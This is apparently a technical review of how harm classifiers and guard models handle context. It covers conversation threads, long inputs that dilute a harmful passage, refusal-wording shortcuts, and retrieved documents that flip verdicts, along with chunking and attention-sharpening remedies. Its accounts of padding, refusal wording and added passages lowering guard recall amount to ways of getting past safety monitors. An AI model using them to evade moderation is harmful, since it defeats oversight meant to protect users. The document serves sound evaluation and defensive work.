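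A more likely cause is that the classifier could not tell which part of the text to judge. The two-segment version received the same messages with the target marked off, and on the Reddit hate speech data this alone brought F1 back up from 0.669 to 0.799. Confusing the target with its context would seriously hurt accuracy there, because each message in a conversation serves as the target in turn. A hateful message is the target in one example and part of the context in the next, where the correct label may be "harmless". But this can't be the whole explanation, because performance fell only slightly on the chatbot dialogues, which had the same structure, and marking the target recovered only about a fifth of the loss on the adversarial dialogues.

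### Results where context was needed

Anuchitanukul and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the 356 abusive Reddit comments in the test set that annotators could not judge without the conversation. F1 was 0.562 with the target comment alone, 0.550 with joined context and 0.681 with separately encoded context. Because all 356 comments are toxic, F1 here depends only on recall, which rose from about 39 percent with the target alone to about 52 percent with separate encoding. Separate encoding also slightly raised F1 on the whole dataset, so any extra false alarms from flagging more comments did not cancel the gain.

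The Twitter results are much weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports gains of 0.14 on the whole dataset and 0.17 on the tweets whose label had changed with context, but in the paper's table, the best design raised F1 from 0.403 to 0.413 on the whole dataset and from 0.194 to 0.220 on the changed tweets. Even 0.220 is a poor score. About one in six of the changed tweets was abusive in context, so a program that flagged every changed tweet would score 0.28.

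The paper marks several of its gains as statistically significant, but its test checks whether two sets of scores have different distributions. The result could be significant if all of a model's scores had moved upward, even if the model were no more accurate. McNemar's test would have been a better choice.

The Twitter experiments also show why scores on tweets whose labels changed should be reported alongside scores on the whole test set. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only on artificial examples, many of which had swear words in harmless messages and none in toxic ones. F1 on the changed tweets doubled to 0.449, but on the whole test set it fell from 0.413 to 0.237. The model had probably learned to treat swearing as a sign that a message was harmless, which works well on a test set made up of exceptions to the usual pattern.

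### When the label depends on the parent comment

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, by Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), reports that context significantly helped its classifiers, which sorted Reddit comments into hate, neutral and counter-hate, meaning comments that challenge or condemn hate in another comment. In one example, the parent comment suggests hitting a woman in the face with a chair, and the reply is "A brick is more effective." Annotators who saw only the reply called it neutral, while those who also saw the parent called it hate. Across the 6,846 comments, 38.3 percent of labels changed when annotators saw the parent.

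The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on the in-context labels. One version received only the target, and another received the parent and target with a separator between them. They repeated the comparison with two kinds of additional training data. One was comments with less reliable labels. The other came from the related task of deciding whether a reply agrees with or attacks the message before it. The scores are F1 averaged over the three classes, weighted by class size.

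| Training data | Target only | Parent and target |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Plus less reliable labels | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Plus related task | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Plus both | 0.61 | 0.64 |

With only the main data, adding context raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.59 for hate and from 0.38 to 0.44 for counter-hate. Recall for hate rose from 55 to 62 percent, and precision stayed at 56 percent. An operator would hope for this result, because the classifier catches more hate and its flags are right just as often.

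The evidence for statistical significance is weaker than the paper's summary implies. The paper uses McNemar's test to compare every model with the simplest one, which had neither the parent comment nor additional data. The improvement from 0.58 to 0.64 is significant, but adding the data without the parent comment produces half of it. The paper reports no test for the matched comparison, 0.61 against 0.64, and does not mark the rise from 0.58 to 0.61 on the main data as significant. Still, context helped in all four matched comparisons, although these are not independent because they share one test set.

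The researchers read the errors that adding the parent comment had corrected. In 48 percent of them, the target comment contained too little information to be judged alone. Another 27 percent involved negation, and 19 percent involved sarcasm or irony.

### Why these studies disagree

The share of labels that depend on context is probably the most important difference. It was about 5 percent in the small Wikipedia sample and 38 percent in the data of Yu, Blanco and Hong, who searched for comments containing hate words and then collected the parent comments and replies. Their test set had about 710 comments. If 38 percent of those depended on the parent, context could have helped the classifier on about 270 comments, while each test split of the Wikipedia data had only about 30 toxic comments in total.

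The effect of context also depends on the task. Counter-hate is by definition a response, so its label depends partly on the parent comment, whereas toxicity is often visible in the target comment alone. Earlier results summarised in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* fit this pattern. Pérez and colleagues (2023) added news headlines and earlier comments to hate speech classifiers, and F1 rose by two points when the classifier only had to detect hate but by six when it had to identify the type. Markov and Daelemans (2022) gained six points from adding earlier replies when the task was to identify whom a hateful comment attacked.

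The input format explains much of the disagreement among Anuchitanukul and colleagues' results. On the same Reddit hate speech conversations and labels, adding context lowered the classifier's score by 13 points when context and comment were joined into one undivided text, but raised it by less than one point when the context was supplied separately. Yu, Blanco and Hong used a single parent comment as context and always marked the boundary with a separator. A negative result from joined text is therefore a reason to try another format before giving up on context.

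### Repetitions with newer models

These classifiers are all several years old, and BERT is far smaller than current language models. The studies are still useful examples of how to run the comparison and how it can mislead, but we can't use them to predict what a current model will do with the same conversation.

The closest recent repetition still uses encoders, some of them newer. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) collected 7,388 pairs of social media posts and replies in English and Danish. They fine-tuned four multilingual models to decide whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the post. They trained one version of each model with the post and one without it, using the same labels.

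| Model | Hateful class F1, reply only | Hateful class F1, with post | Average F1 over three tasks, reply only | Average F1 over three tasks, with post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.813 | 0.816 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.790 | 0.793 |

Dencker and colleagues call the improvements from adding context marginal and inconsistent. For mmBERT, the average rose slightly while F1 for hateful replies fell by 18 points, so a reader who saw only the average would miss the drop. Truncation is not a plausible cause, because the combined texts averaged 84 tokens and the limit was 512. The two larger models held steady on hateful replies and the two smaller ones got worse, perhaps because using context requires model capacity. But four models are too few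 to establish that, and one unlucky training run could account for mmBERT's result.

Adding the earlier post helped little even on the agreement task, which cannot be defined without that post. On this task, multilingual-e5-large scored 0.71 from the reply alone and 0.72 with the post. Replies evidently contain many clues to whether they agree with something, and the models made little use of the post.

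Prompted language models have shown larger gains from a different kind of context, a short description of the video or post being commented on. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four models on 4,500 comments with and without this description. Recall rose by 12 percentage points on average with the description. GPT-4.1 missed 708 toxic comments instead of 962, and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 494 instead of 912. Every model missed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the description explained that it was about a politician struggling through an interview. These counts cover only missed toxic comments, so they would also fall if the descriptions simply made the models flag more comments. A one-sentence description is also easier for a model to use than a long exchange of messages.

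Results with parent comments are less encouraging. Yue and Vance found that when Claude Haiku 5.5 saw the parent, its labels showed a false rise in toxicity of 1.92 percentage points per level of thread depth. On the same replies, the raters whom Xenos and colleagues had shown the parent reported a fall of 0.13.

Yue and Vance also measured how much more likely a reply was to be rated toxic when its parent comment was toxic. For human raters, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when they saw the parent, but it fell for all seven language models. These ratios indicate where errors occur but not how many there are, so they don't show that the models were less accurate overall. They do show that a capable model can use context differently from the people whose labels it is supposed to match.

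The full comparison is easy to run on a prompted model because it needs no training. The operator can give the model the same target messages and instructions with and without the conversation, then compare both sets of answers with the in-context labels. In both runs, the instructions should specify which message to judge, so that errors caused by vague instructions aren't mistaken for an effect of context.

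## Check whether surrounding text dilutes the harmful passage

A classifier can fail to detect harmful text as that text becomes a smaller share of the input. This dilution can occur even if the added text is harmless and irrelevant, so a team can test for it separately from other effects of conversational context. The team takes a passage that the classifier normally flags, surrounds it with more and more harmless text, and checks whether the classifier stops flagging it.

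Chen and colleagues tested this on a large scale in August 2026. They took labelled prompts and chatbot responses from 17 public safety benchmarks and surrounded each with text from English Wikipedia, bringing the total length to between 256 and 32,768 words. They had first discarded any Wikipedia text flagged by at least one of a group of guard models. They placed the labelled passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Of the 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contained an unsafe passage. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

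### How far recall fell

The table shows unsafe recall in percent for seven of the configurations, with the mean of all 15 in the last row.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
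| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50 points, while mean safe recall rose only from 87 percent at the shortest length to 88 percent at the longest. Most of the models answered "safe" more often, and 11 of the 15 configurations raised fewer false alarms on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Part of the lost recall may therefore be a shift in scores that a lower threshold would correct, but we can't tell how much from the verdicts alone.

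WildGuard fell furthest, catching just two of the 2,200 unsafe passages at the longest length. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that the model was trained on about 49,000 standalone prompts and 38,000 prompt-response pairs, so long documents were probably unfamiliar to it. It also had a problem unrelated to missing the harmful passage. For 40 percent of the longest inputs, it did not give a readable verdict, and the researchers counted these outputs as wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron Guard V3 did the same on 36 percent. An operator can detect this failure by counting unreadable outputs, and should make sure the software doesn't treat them as "safe".

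ShieldGemma's zeros could also result from its context limit. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a context length of 8,192 tokens for the model Google built ShieldGemma on, and an input of 16,384 words is well over that. But ShieldGemma's recall had already dropped from 41 to 7 percent at 4,096 words, which should still fit.

The most robust model was gpt-oss-safeguard, which lost 15 points. It was the largest model in the test, with 20 billion parameters, and it reasons about the policy before answering. Reasoning alone is probably not enough, since two smaller models that also write out their reasons did much worse. GuardReasoner fell from 88 to 45 percent and Nvidia's NemotronReasoning from 77 to 15 percent.

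The average fell at every length, but some models recovered slightly. Nemotron Guard V2 improved from 17 percent at 4,096 words to 25 percent at 32,768, and Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Guard V3 rose a little between the last two lengths. A team should therefore test its own model at several lengths instead of assuming a smooth decline.

Models also found unsafe passages in long prompts more easily at the start or end than in the middle, and the difference reached 31 points at 16,384 words. In long chatbot responses, they found passages most easily at the start and did about as badly at the end as in the middle. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end of a prompt fell suddenly from 55 to 31 percent. Either truncated prompts or unreadable outputs could explain that drop.

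Wikipedia articles are not much like conversations, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models with other filler. With real multi-turn chats, mean unsafe recall fell from 69 percent at 256 words to 44 percent at 2,048 and 27 percent at 32,768. With computer code it fell from 84 to 49 percent, and with Chinese Wikipedia from 72 to 39. Each figure is based on only about 50 unsafe passages, but the drop with chats is too large to be chance. The chats were unrelated to the passages, so this test doesn't show what happens when a message appears in its own conversation.

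### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler lengthens the input and shrinks its harmful share, and either change could lower recall. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues created 8,800 inputs without filler by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the required length, which kept the harmful share at 100 percent. They compared these inputs with the filler inputs on 13 configurations, leaving out the two loose settings.

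| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

The researchers conclude that dilution causes most of the loss and length itself a smaller part. That is probably right, but the effects don't separate cleanly into 33 points for dilution and 18 for length. Repeating the harmful passage removes the filler, but it also gives the model more chances to notice the passage. Even at 256 words, repetition gave an advantage of 9 points. If extra copies help more as they accumulate, they hide some of the loss from length, and the true effect of length is larger than 18 points. On the other hand, thousands of words of pure repetition are a very unusual input, and some models may fail for that reason alone.

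The paper also shows that recall drops steadily as the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of the words. For prompts, recall was 74 percent when the passage made up at least half of the input and 32 percent when it made up less than 0.5 percent. This is consistent with dilution but adds little evidence for it, because a passage of ordinary length can be such a small share only if the input is very long.

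The test labels a long text as unsafe if it contains one unsafe passage. That is the right rule for an operator who wants to catch any harmful passage, but a guard model may have learned to judge what a prompt is mainly about. Some of the "misses" could therefore be reasonable judgments of the text as a whole. For models that accept instructions, clearly telling them to flag the text if any part of it violates the policy would reduce this ambiguity.

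### From attention to verdict

The way a transformer divides its attention explains how harmless text could have this effect. A function called softmax turns each token's raw score into its attention weight. Suppose *m* harmful tokens each have *r* times the weight of a filler token, and there are *n* filler tokens. The harmful passage then receives this share of the attention:

*mr* / (*mr* + *n*).

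If 100 harmful tokens each have 10 times the attention weight of a filler token, they receive 91 percent of the attention (1,000/1,100) when there are 100 filler tokens, but 9 percent (1,000/11,000) when there are 10,000. Each harmful token still has 10 times the weight of a filler token, but the filler tokens together now receive most of the attention.

Softmax divides all the raw scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to weights. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two weights, so each harmful token now has 100 times the weight of a filler token instead of 10. Beside 10,000 filler tokens, the harmful tokens' share of the weight becomes 10,000/20,000, or 50 percent. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives the general rule that softmax can pick out one item among *n* others only if its raw score exceeds theirs by more than about log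 *n* times the temperature. A longer text therefore needs a wider margin or a lower temperature.

Lowering the temperature helps only if the harmful tokens have the highest scores. Suppose the example also included 20 harmless tokens, perhaps from a quoted insult, each with 50 times the weight of ordinary filler. At the original temperature, those 20 tokens together would get 8 percent of the attention, the same as the harmful passage. At half the temperature, they would get 71 percent and the harmful passage would get 14 percent.

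Sharpening a network's attention barely helped in one small experiment and helped greatly in another. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on sets of 16,384. Adjusting the temperature raised its accuracy from 12.4 to 14.0 percent, and they note that the wrong item may have the highest score. One of Mohsenvand's networks scored 42 percent on sets of 4,096 items, but at least 99.96 percent when it used only the top-scoring items, with no retraining. That network had learned to rank the items correctly but spread its attention over too many of them.

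Chen and colleagues looked for dilution inside six of their guard models by measuring attention from the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of this attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the share on the filler rose. The inputs had become 128 times longer, so the models limited dilution considerably but did not prevent it.

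They next measured the logit margin, the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". As the filler grew, the mean margin on unsafe inputs shrank in all six models, and in several models it fell below zero for many inputs, which changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". With the repeated passages, attention on the harmful text rose and the margins showed no general decline. This suggests that the 18-point loss in the repetition test came largely from models outside this group, such as ShieldGemma, whose context limit was shorter than the longest inputs.

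Attention, margin and recall might all fall as length increases without one causing another to fall, so the researchers calculated partial correlations. These measure how closely two quantities vary together after subtracting what length predicts for each. The researchers averaged each quantity for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths, which gave 48 data points.

| Pair | Partial correlation |
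|---|---|
| Attention on the passage and logit margin | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and recall | 0.83 |
| Attention on the passage and recall | 0.56 |

The 0.83 is unsurprising because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The correlations with attention are more informative, but differences between the six models may explain some of them. The paper describes this evidence as "not strict causality".

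Interventions are better evidence because they change one part of the process and measure the effect. On unsafe inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six models had an average recall of 47.8 percent. When the researchers hid all the filler from the models' attention, recall rose to 70.2 percent. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0 percent. Shortening the visible text was therefore not enough to restore detection. The models still flagged 24 percent of these inputs even with the harmful passage hidden, so some of the flags in the unmodified test may also have been for reasons unrelated to the passage.

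The second intervention was on attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. A few heads, mostly a little past the middle of the network, consistently put far more attention per token on the unsafe passage than on the filler. The researchers selected the top 5 percent and multiplied their attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads clearly contribute to detection, but even the eightfold increase recovered only a small part of the loss. Dilution of the final token's attention in these heads is one cause of the missed harm, but probably not the only one.

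### Whether length alone does damage

Studies of general language models disagree about whether length itself does harm. For *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite all the relevant text for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24 percent lower than with no insertion. Accuracy also fell when they inserted blank space, and even when they hid the inserted tokens from the model's attention. If guard models are similar, some of their accuracy loss on long inputs would remain even if every harmful passage received enough attention.

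Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the evidence from hidden text. Liu tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on looking up a four-digit code in a long context. With harmless filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 percent at up to 32,000 tokens. Hiding the same filler cut accuracy to about half, apparently because it left a long gap in the position numbers, which does not occur in training. Hidden text is therefore a poor substitute for harmless text when testing the effect of length. The hidden filler in the guard-model experiment may have had the same side effect, and without it recall could have risen above 70.2 percent.

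In Liu's test, accuracy fell because of rival statements that gave a different code for the same item. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format, including some rivals, accuracy was between 11 and 21 percent on inputs of 8,000 tokens or more. Attention on the correct statement predicted the losses much better than length did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy until this attention fell to about 35 percent, and then failed abruptly. A similar threshold might explain why PolyGuard's performance held steady up to 4,096 words and then declined quickly.

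Wikipedia text greatly reduces guard models' performance, but harmless filler doesn't reduce a small model's performance in a lookup task. One likely reason is that a lookup question repeats the exact words to search for, as in "the secret code of the river". A guard model has to find anything that violates a policy, and the policy may not share any words with the passage. Guard models have also had little training on long text.

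Harm detection also has no obvious equivalent of rival statements. Harmless text on a sensitive subject does not contradict a harmful passage in the way that one code contradicts another, so the lookup result is not a good reason to expect on-topic conversation to be especially damaging. Chen and colleagues compared random Wikipedia text with text on the same topic as the unsafe passage, and recall was 2 to 4 points higher with the related text. They suggest that a related topic keeps the model sensitive to risk.

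### Language models asked to find harmful sentences

Dilution also affects general language models that are instructed, rather than specially trained, to detect harmful text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless social media posts and Wikipedia comments at random, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They tested toxic language, offensive language and hate speech separately, with inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens and 128 random mixtures per setting. Two models also received inputs of up to 30,000 tokens.

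In the dilution test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell. Precision would normally fall as the share of harmless sentences grew, but recall would not necessarily fall, because the model had the same number of harmful sentences to find. However, 200 numbered sentences are harder to keep track of than 20, so some of the misses may be mistakes in listing sentences rather than in judging harm.

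A second experiment kept the length fixed and varied the harmful share from 5 to 50 percent. Recall rose with the share at every length. This supports dilution better than the first experiment does, because the inputs being compared were equally long. It also avoids a problem with repeating one passage, which gives the model several chances to find the same content. Here, recall counts each harmful sentence separately. Adding harmful sentences could still raise recall indirectly, by making the model more likely to flag other sentences. Recall also fell as inputs grew longer, which suggests that share and length both matter.

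The proportion of sentences the models listed as harmful was usually close to the true proportion, even when they listed the wrong sentences. An operator who checked only whether the overall flag rate looked plausible would miss these errors.

When these models judged sentences one at a time, they had the opposite problem and flagged too many. Llama 3 caught 98 percent of toxic comments but flagged 37 percent of all comments, although only 11 percent were toxic. Surrounding sentences made it more selective. When 5 or 10 percent of the sentences in a mixed input were harmful, its macro-averaged F1 for hate speech and offensive language was slightly higher than when it judged single sentences. So added text can lower a prompted model's recall and still improve its overall accuracy, at least when the input is fairly short.

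Explicit harm was easier to find than implied harm, even in single sentences, where Qwen 2.5 caught 87 percent of explicitly offensive sentences and 59 percent of implicitly offensive ones. Harmful sentences were usually easiest to find near the beginning and hardest to find near the end. A monitor that places the newest message last may therefore put it in the worst position, although the results for guard models suggest that the end is a good position in prompts. Repeating the target after the instructions, or moving it to the front, is easy to test.

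### Averaging in text classifiers

Dilution can be more direct in a classifier that averages over the whole text. If an encoder gives every token equal weight in its final vector, 100 harmful tokens among 10,100 contribute about 1 percent of the average. The same is true of probes that average over tokens. The loss can be smaller in practice, because the encoder's attention may already have spread information about the harm to other tokens. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that pooling makes the vectors of long texts less distinct, especially when the text changes topic. That work was on document search rather than harm detection, but a conversation that moves from holiday plans to a threat also changes topic.

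*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used Perspective to score whole documents, then scored the same documents in pieces of 2,000 or 5,000 characters and averaged the results. The scores differed, and the researchers concluded that a whole-document score would be inaccurate for the individual pieces.

Many encoders cannot read a long text at once, so splitting it is already common. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of small encoders that detect attempts to manipulate a language model, has a limit of 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning every segment. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) checked peer-review comments for toxicity with 510-token windows that started every 256 tokens, and kept the highest score from any window. Because neighbouring windows overlap by 254 tokens, any harmful passage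 up to that length appears whole in at least one. Using the highest score also prevents harmless windows from lowering the result.

### Two remedies and their costs

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no further training. The simpler one, chunking, divides the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the guard model classify each piece, and flags the whole input if the model flags any piece. Unlike the windows in the peer-review study, these pieces do not overlap, so a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two.

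The other remedy, attention sharpening, lowers the softmax temperature in the heads that attend most to unsafe passages. It requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it on a commercial service. For inputs of 512 words or more, halving the temperature in the top 10 percent of heads was the best or nearly best choice. On short inputs, dividing it by ten in the same heads gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged, as the example with the quoted insult would suggest.

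| Input length | F1, unmodified | F1, best fixed chunk size | F1, best fixed sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.8 | 74.2 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 78.1 | 56.2 |

These scores are F1 percentages for the unsafe class, averaged over six guard models. Chunking slightly lowered the score at 256 words but almost eliminated the decline at longer lengths. Sharpening recovered less than half of the loss on the longest inputs.

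Because the best setting depends on length, the researchers added a routing rule. The guard model first classifies the whole input. If the verdict is "unsafe", the rule keeps it. If it is "safe", the software looks up the best chunk size or sharpening setting for the input's length and type (prompt or response), then runs the model again unless the lookup table specifies no second run.

This rule can only change verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe", so it can never lower recall. Higher recall doesn't show whether the extra flags are correct, so false alarms need a separate check on harmless inputs. The next table gives F1 for unsafe items and the false positive rate, both in percent, on the three test sets that included harmless items.

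| Test set | F1: unmodified | F1: chunking | F1: sharpening | False positives: unmodified | False positives: chunking | False positives: sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New passages in Wikipedia filler | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Long responses from Qwen3Guard's test set | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Long responses from ReasoningShield's test set | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

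On the first test set, chunking raised the false positive rate from 17 to 29 percent. F1 still improved greatly because more than half of the test inputs were unsafe. Harmful inputs are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were harmful, a false positive rate of 29.4 percent would produce about 2,900 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught every harmful input, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

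Some false positive rates in the table fell, but the routing rule cannot lower them when the first verdict is readable. Most likely, the first run often produced unreadable output. The researchers counted unreadable output on a harmless input as a false positive, and a second run could replace it with a readable "safe". An operator who already handles unreadable outputs properly should not expect that improvement.

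More chunks produce more false alarms, because each chunk is another chance for a mistake. For 32,768-word texts, the false positive rate was 35 percent with 512-word chunks and 75 percent with 64-word chunks. The rates may be higher in real conversations, because the researchers had removed Wikipedia text that guard models flagged. Real conversations contain swearing, medical questions and other harmless material that these models would flag more often.

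The rule improved the main score by an average of 21.8 points with chunking and 12.6 with sharpening across five test sets. Two of the sets contain no harmless inputs, so false alarms could not reduce the score on them. With chunking, Nemotron Guard V3 gained 40 points, but Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 and PolyGuard lost 0.1. The rule may bring little improvement to a model that already handles long text well, and it still adds false alarms.

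The full routing rule may not be worth the trouble either. Using one fixed chunk size for each model raised the average score over the five sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and choosing settings by length and type of text raised it only to 83.6. Chunking with the rule required 1.4 times as much processing as a single run at 256 words and 2.9 times as much at 32,768. Sharpening required 1.5 to 1.8 times as much.

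### Irrelevant filler and relevant dialogue

All three test sets in the table place a self-contained passage in unrelated text, which is the case chunking suits best. In a real conversation, the target may be harmful only because of earlier messages, so chunking can remove necessary evidence along with the dilution. For example, a chatbot's reply "That takes real discipline" looks innocent in a chunk that omits the user's statement that they have eaten nothing for three days.

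Dilution on this scale probably plays little part in the studies of short comment threads. In the conversations that Anuchitanukul and colleagues used, the target and its context averaged fewer than 200 words, while the shortest inputs in the guard-model test had 256. Dilution is a much more likely cause of missed harm in a chat of several thousand words.

A team can separate the effect of irrelevant text from that of relevant dialogue by running the classifier on the same targets under three conditions:

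- the target alone
- the target with its real conversation
- the target with unrelated harmless conversation of the same length and in the same format

The team should choose both harmful and harmless targets whose labels do not change with context, and keep the position of the target and the instructions the same whenever context is present. The unrelated text should be ordinary writing, not blank space. In one of Liu's tests with about 4,000 added tokens, ordinary filler reduced a small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, but blank space reduced it to 36.0 percent.

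| Recall with unrelated text | Recall with the real conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls by about as much | Dilution, length or truncation |
| Stays the same | Falls | Something in the conversation misleads the classifier, or it judges the wrong message |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | Useful information in the conversation makes up for dilution |

If both kinds of text lower recall, counting tokens will show whether truncation is responsible. The team can then keep the total length fixed and replace some filler with more harmful passages, scoring each passage separately as Ghorbanpour and Fraser did. If recall for the original passages rises, the share of harmful text matters, not just the total length. To protect against dilution without discarding the context, the team could judge the target both alone and with its conversation, and flag it if either verdict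 is "unsafe". Like the routing rule, this can only add flags, so the team would need to measure the combined false positive rate.

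## Test for training mismatch and shortcuts

A conversation can mislead a classifier even when it is too short for dilution or truncation to matter. Most harm classifiers were trained on single messages or on one prompt and one response, and a dialogue differs from these in several ways at once. If a classifier handles unrelated filler well but does worse with the real conversation, a team can find out why by changing one part of the input at a time.

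### Four ways a short dialogue can mislead

Suppose one user writes "You're pathetic, delete your account" and another replies "Please stop, I only asked a question." A classifier trained on single comments might flag the polite reply for any of four reasons.

The classifier's scores may be unreliable because its training data never included formatting such as speaker names, turn markers and quoted text. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 was 85 percent on a standard set of single prompts but only 10 percent on records of AI agents using tools.

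The target may be unclear, especially if the software joins the two messages into one text.

The classifier may also pick up the tone of neighbouring turns, even when a separator marks the target. A rude message can raise the score of a polite reply, and friendly messages can lower the score of a threat. On Reddit, the opposite inference is often right. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* compared hateful replies with replies that oppose hate, and found that heavy swearing in the parent comment was a sign that the reply opposed hate, while heavy swearing in the reply was a sign of hate. A classifier that reacts to swearing anywhere in the exchange can't tell these cases apart.

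Finally, the classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as the profanity that predicted Menini and colleagues' labels when annotators saw tweets alone. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut in guard models. In two public training sets, chatbot responses to harmful prompts were almost always labelled harmless if they contained refusal wording. In one set, this was true of all 10,651 refusals. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful material. Adding refusal wording to harmful responses made several guard models change their label to "harmless" far more often than adding control sentences did. For two models trained on more varied safe responses, the two additions had almost the same effect. The researchers changed only the response being judged, so we don't know whether a refusal earlier in a conversation also acts as a shortcut.

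### Harmless documents that change verdicts

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such documents affect guard models. The tests covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, prompted to act as guards.

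The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, they used a keyword search of English Wikipedia to find the five best-matching passages, each at least 1,000 characters long. Every guard judged the query first alone and then in a single user message that placed the passages before it. In a separate test, the guards judged 54,179 responses that eight language models had written when given the passages. The guards judged each response twice, with only the preceding user message changed.

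The main measure was the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict differed between the two runs. It doesn't require correct labels, but it counts corrections and new mistakes alike. The researchers therefore also counted the flips from right to wrong. All the queries came from sets already labeled harmful or safe. The responses had no labels, so the researchers judged a sample of their flips by hand.

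| | Harmful queries | Safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query verdicts that flipped | 10.9% | about 14% |
| Query flips that went from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |
| Response verdicts that flipped | 8.4% | not summarised |
| Sampled response flips that went from right to wrong | 64% of 150 | 62% of 50 |

Models varied widely around these averages. On harmful queries, flip rates ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90 percent of its flips were new mistakes, which implies that its miss rate on harmful queries rose by about 19 percentage points. On responses to harmful queries, only a third of Llama Guard 3's sampled flips were mistakes, so the documents corrected more of its verdicts than they made wrong, though the sample had just 30 flips per model.

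On safe queries, most flips corrected a false alarm. Adding encyclopedia text therefore tended to push verdicts on queries towards "safe", which caused more missed harm and fewer false alarms. The flip rate can't show whether scores fell generally, which a lower threshold could correct, or the ranking of the queries got worse.

The paper's conclusion mentions a drop in quality after adding "only one benign and irrelevant document", but none of its experiments tested exactly that. The single-document test used the best search result, which was usually related to the query. That one document still caused many flips, and for most models, going from one document to ten added few more. When gpt-oss-20b judged responses, for example, its flip rate was 12.4 percent with one document and 15.5 percent with eight. The test of irrelevant text used five random passages. When the models judged queries,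 random passages caused fewer flips than related ones for three models and more for the other two. When they judged responses, the flip rate was 1.4 to 2.6 points lower with random passages than with related ones for every model except gpt-oss-120b.

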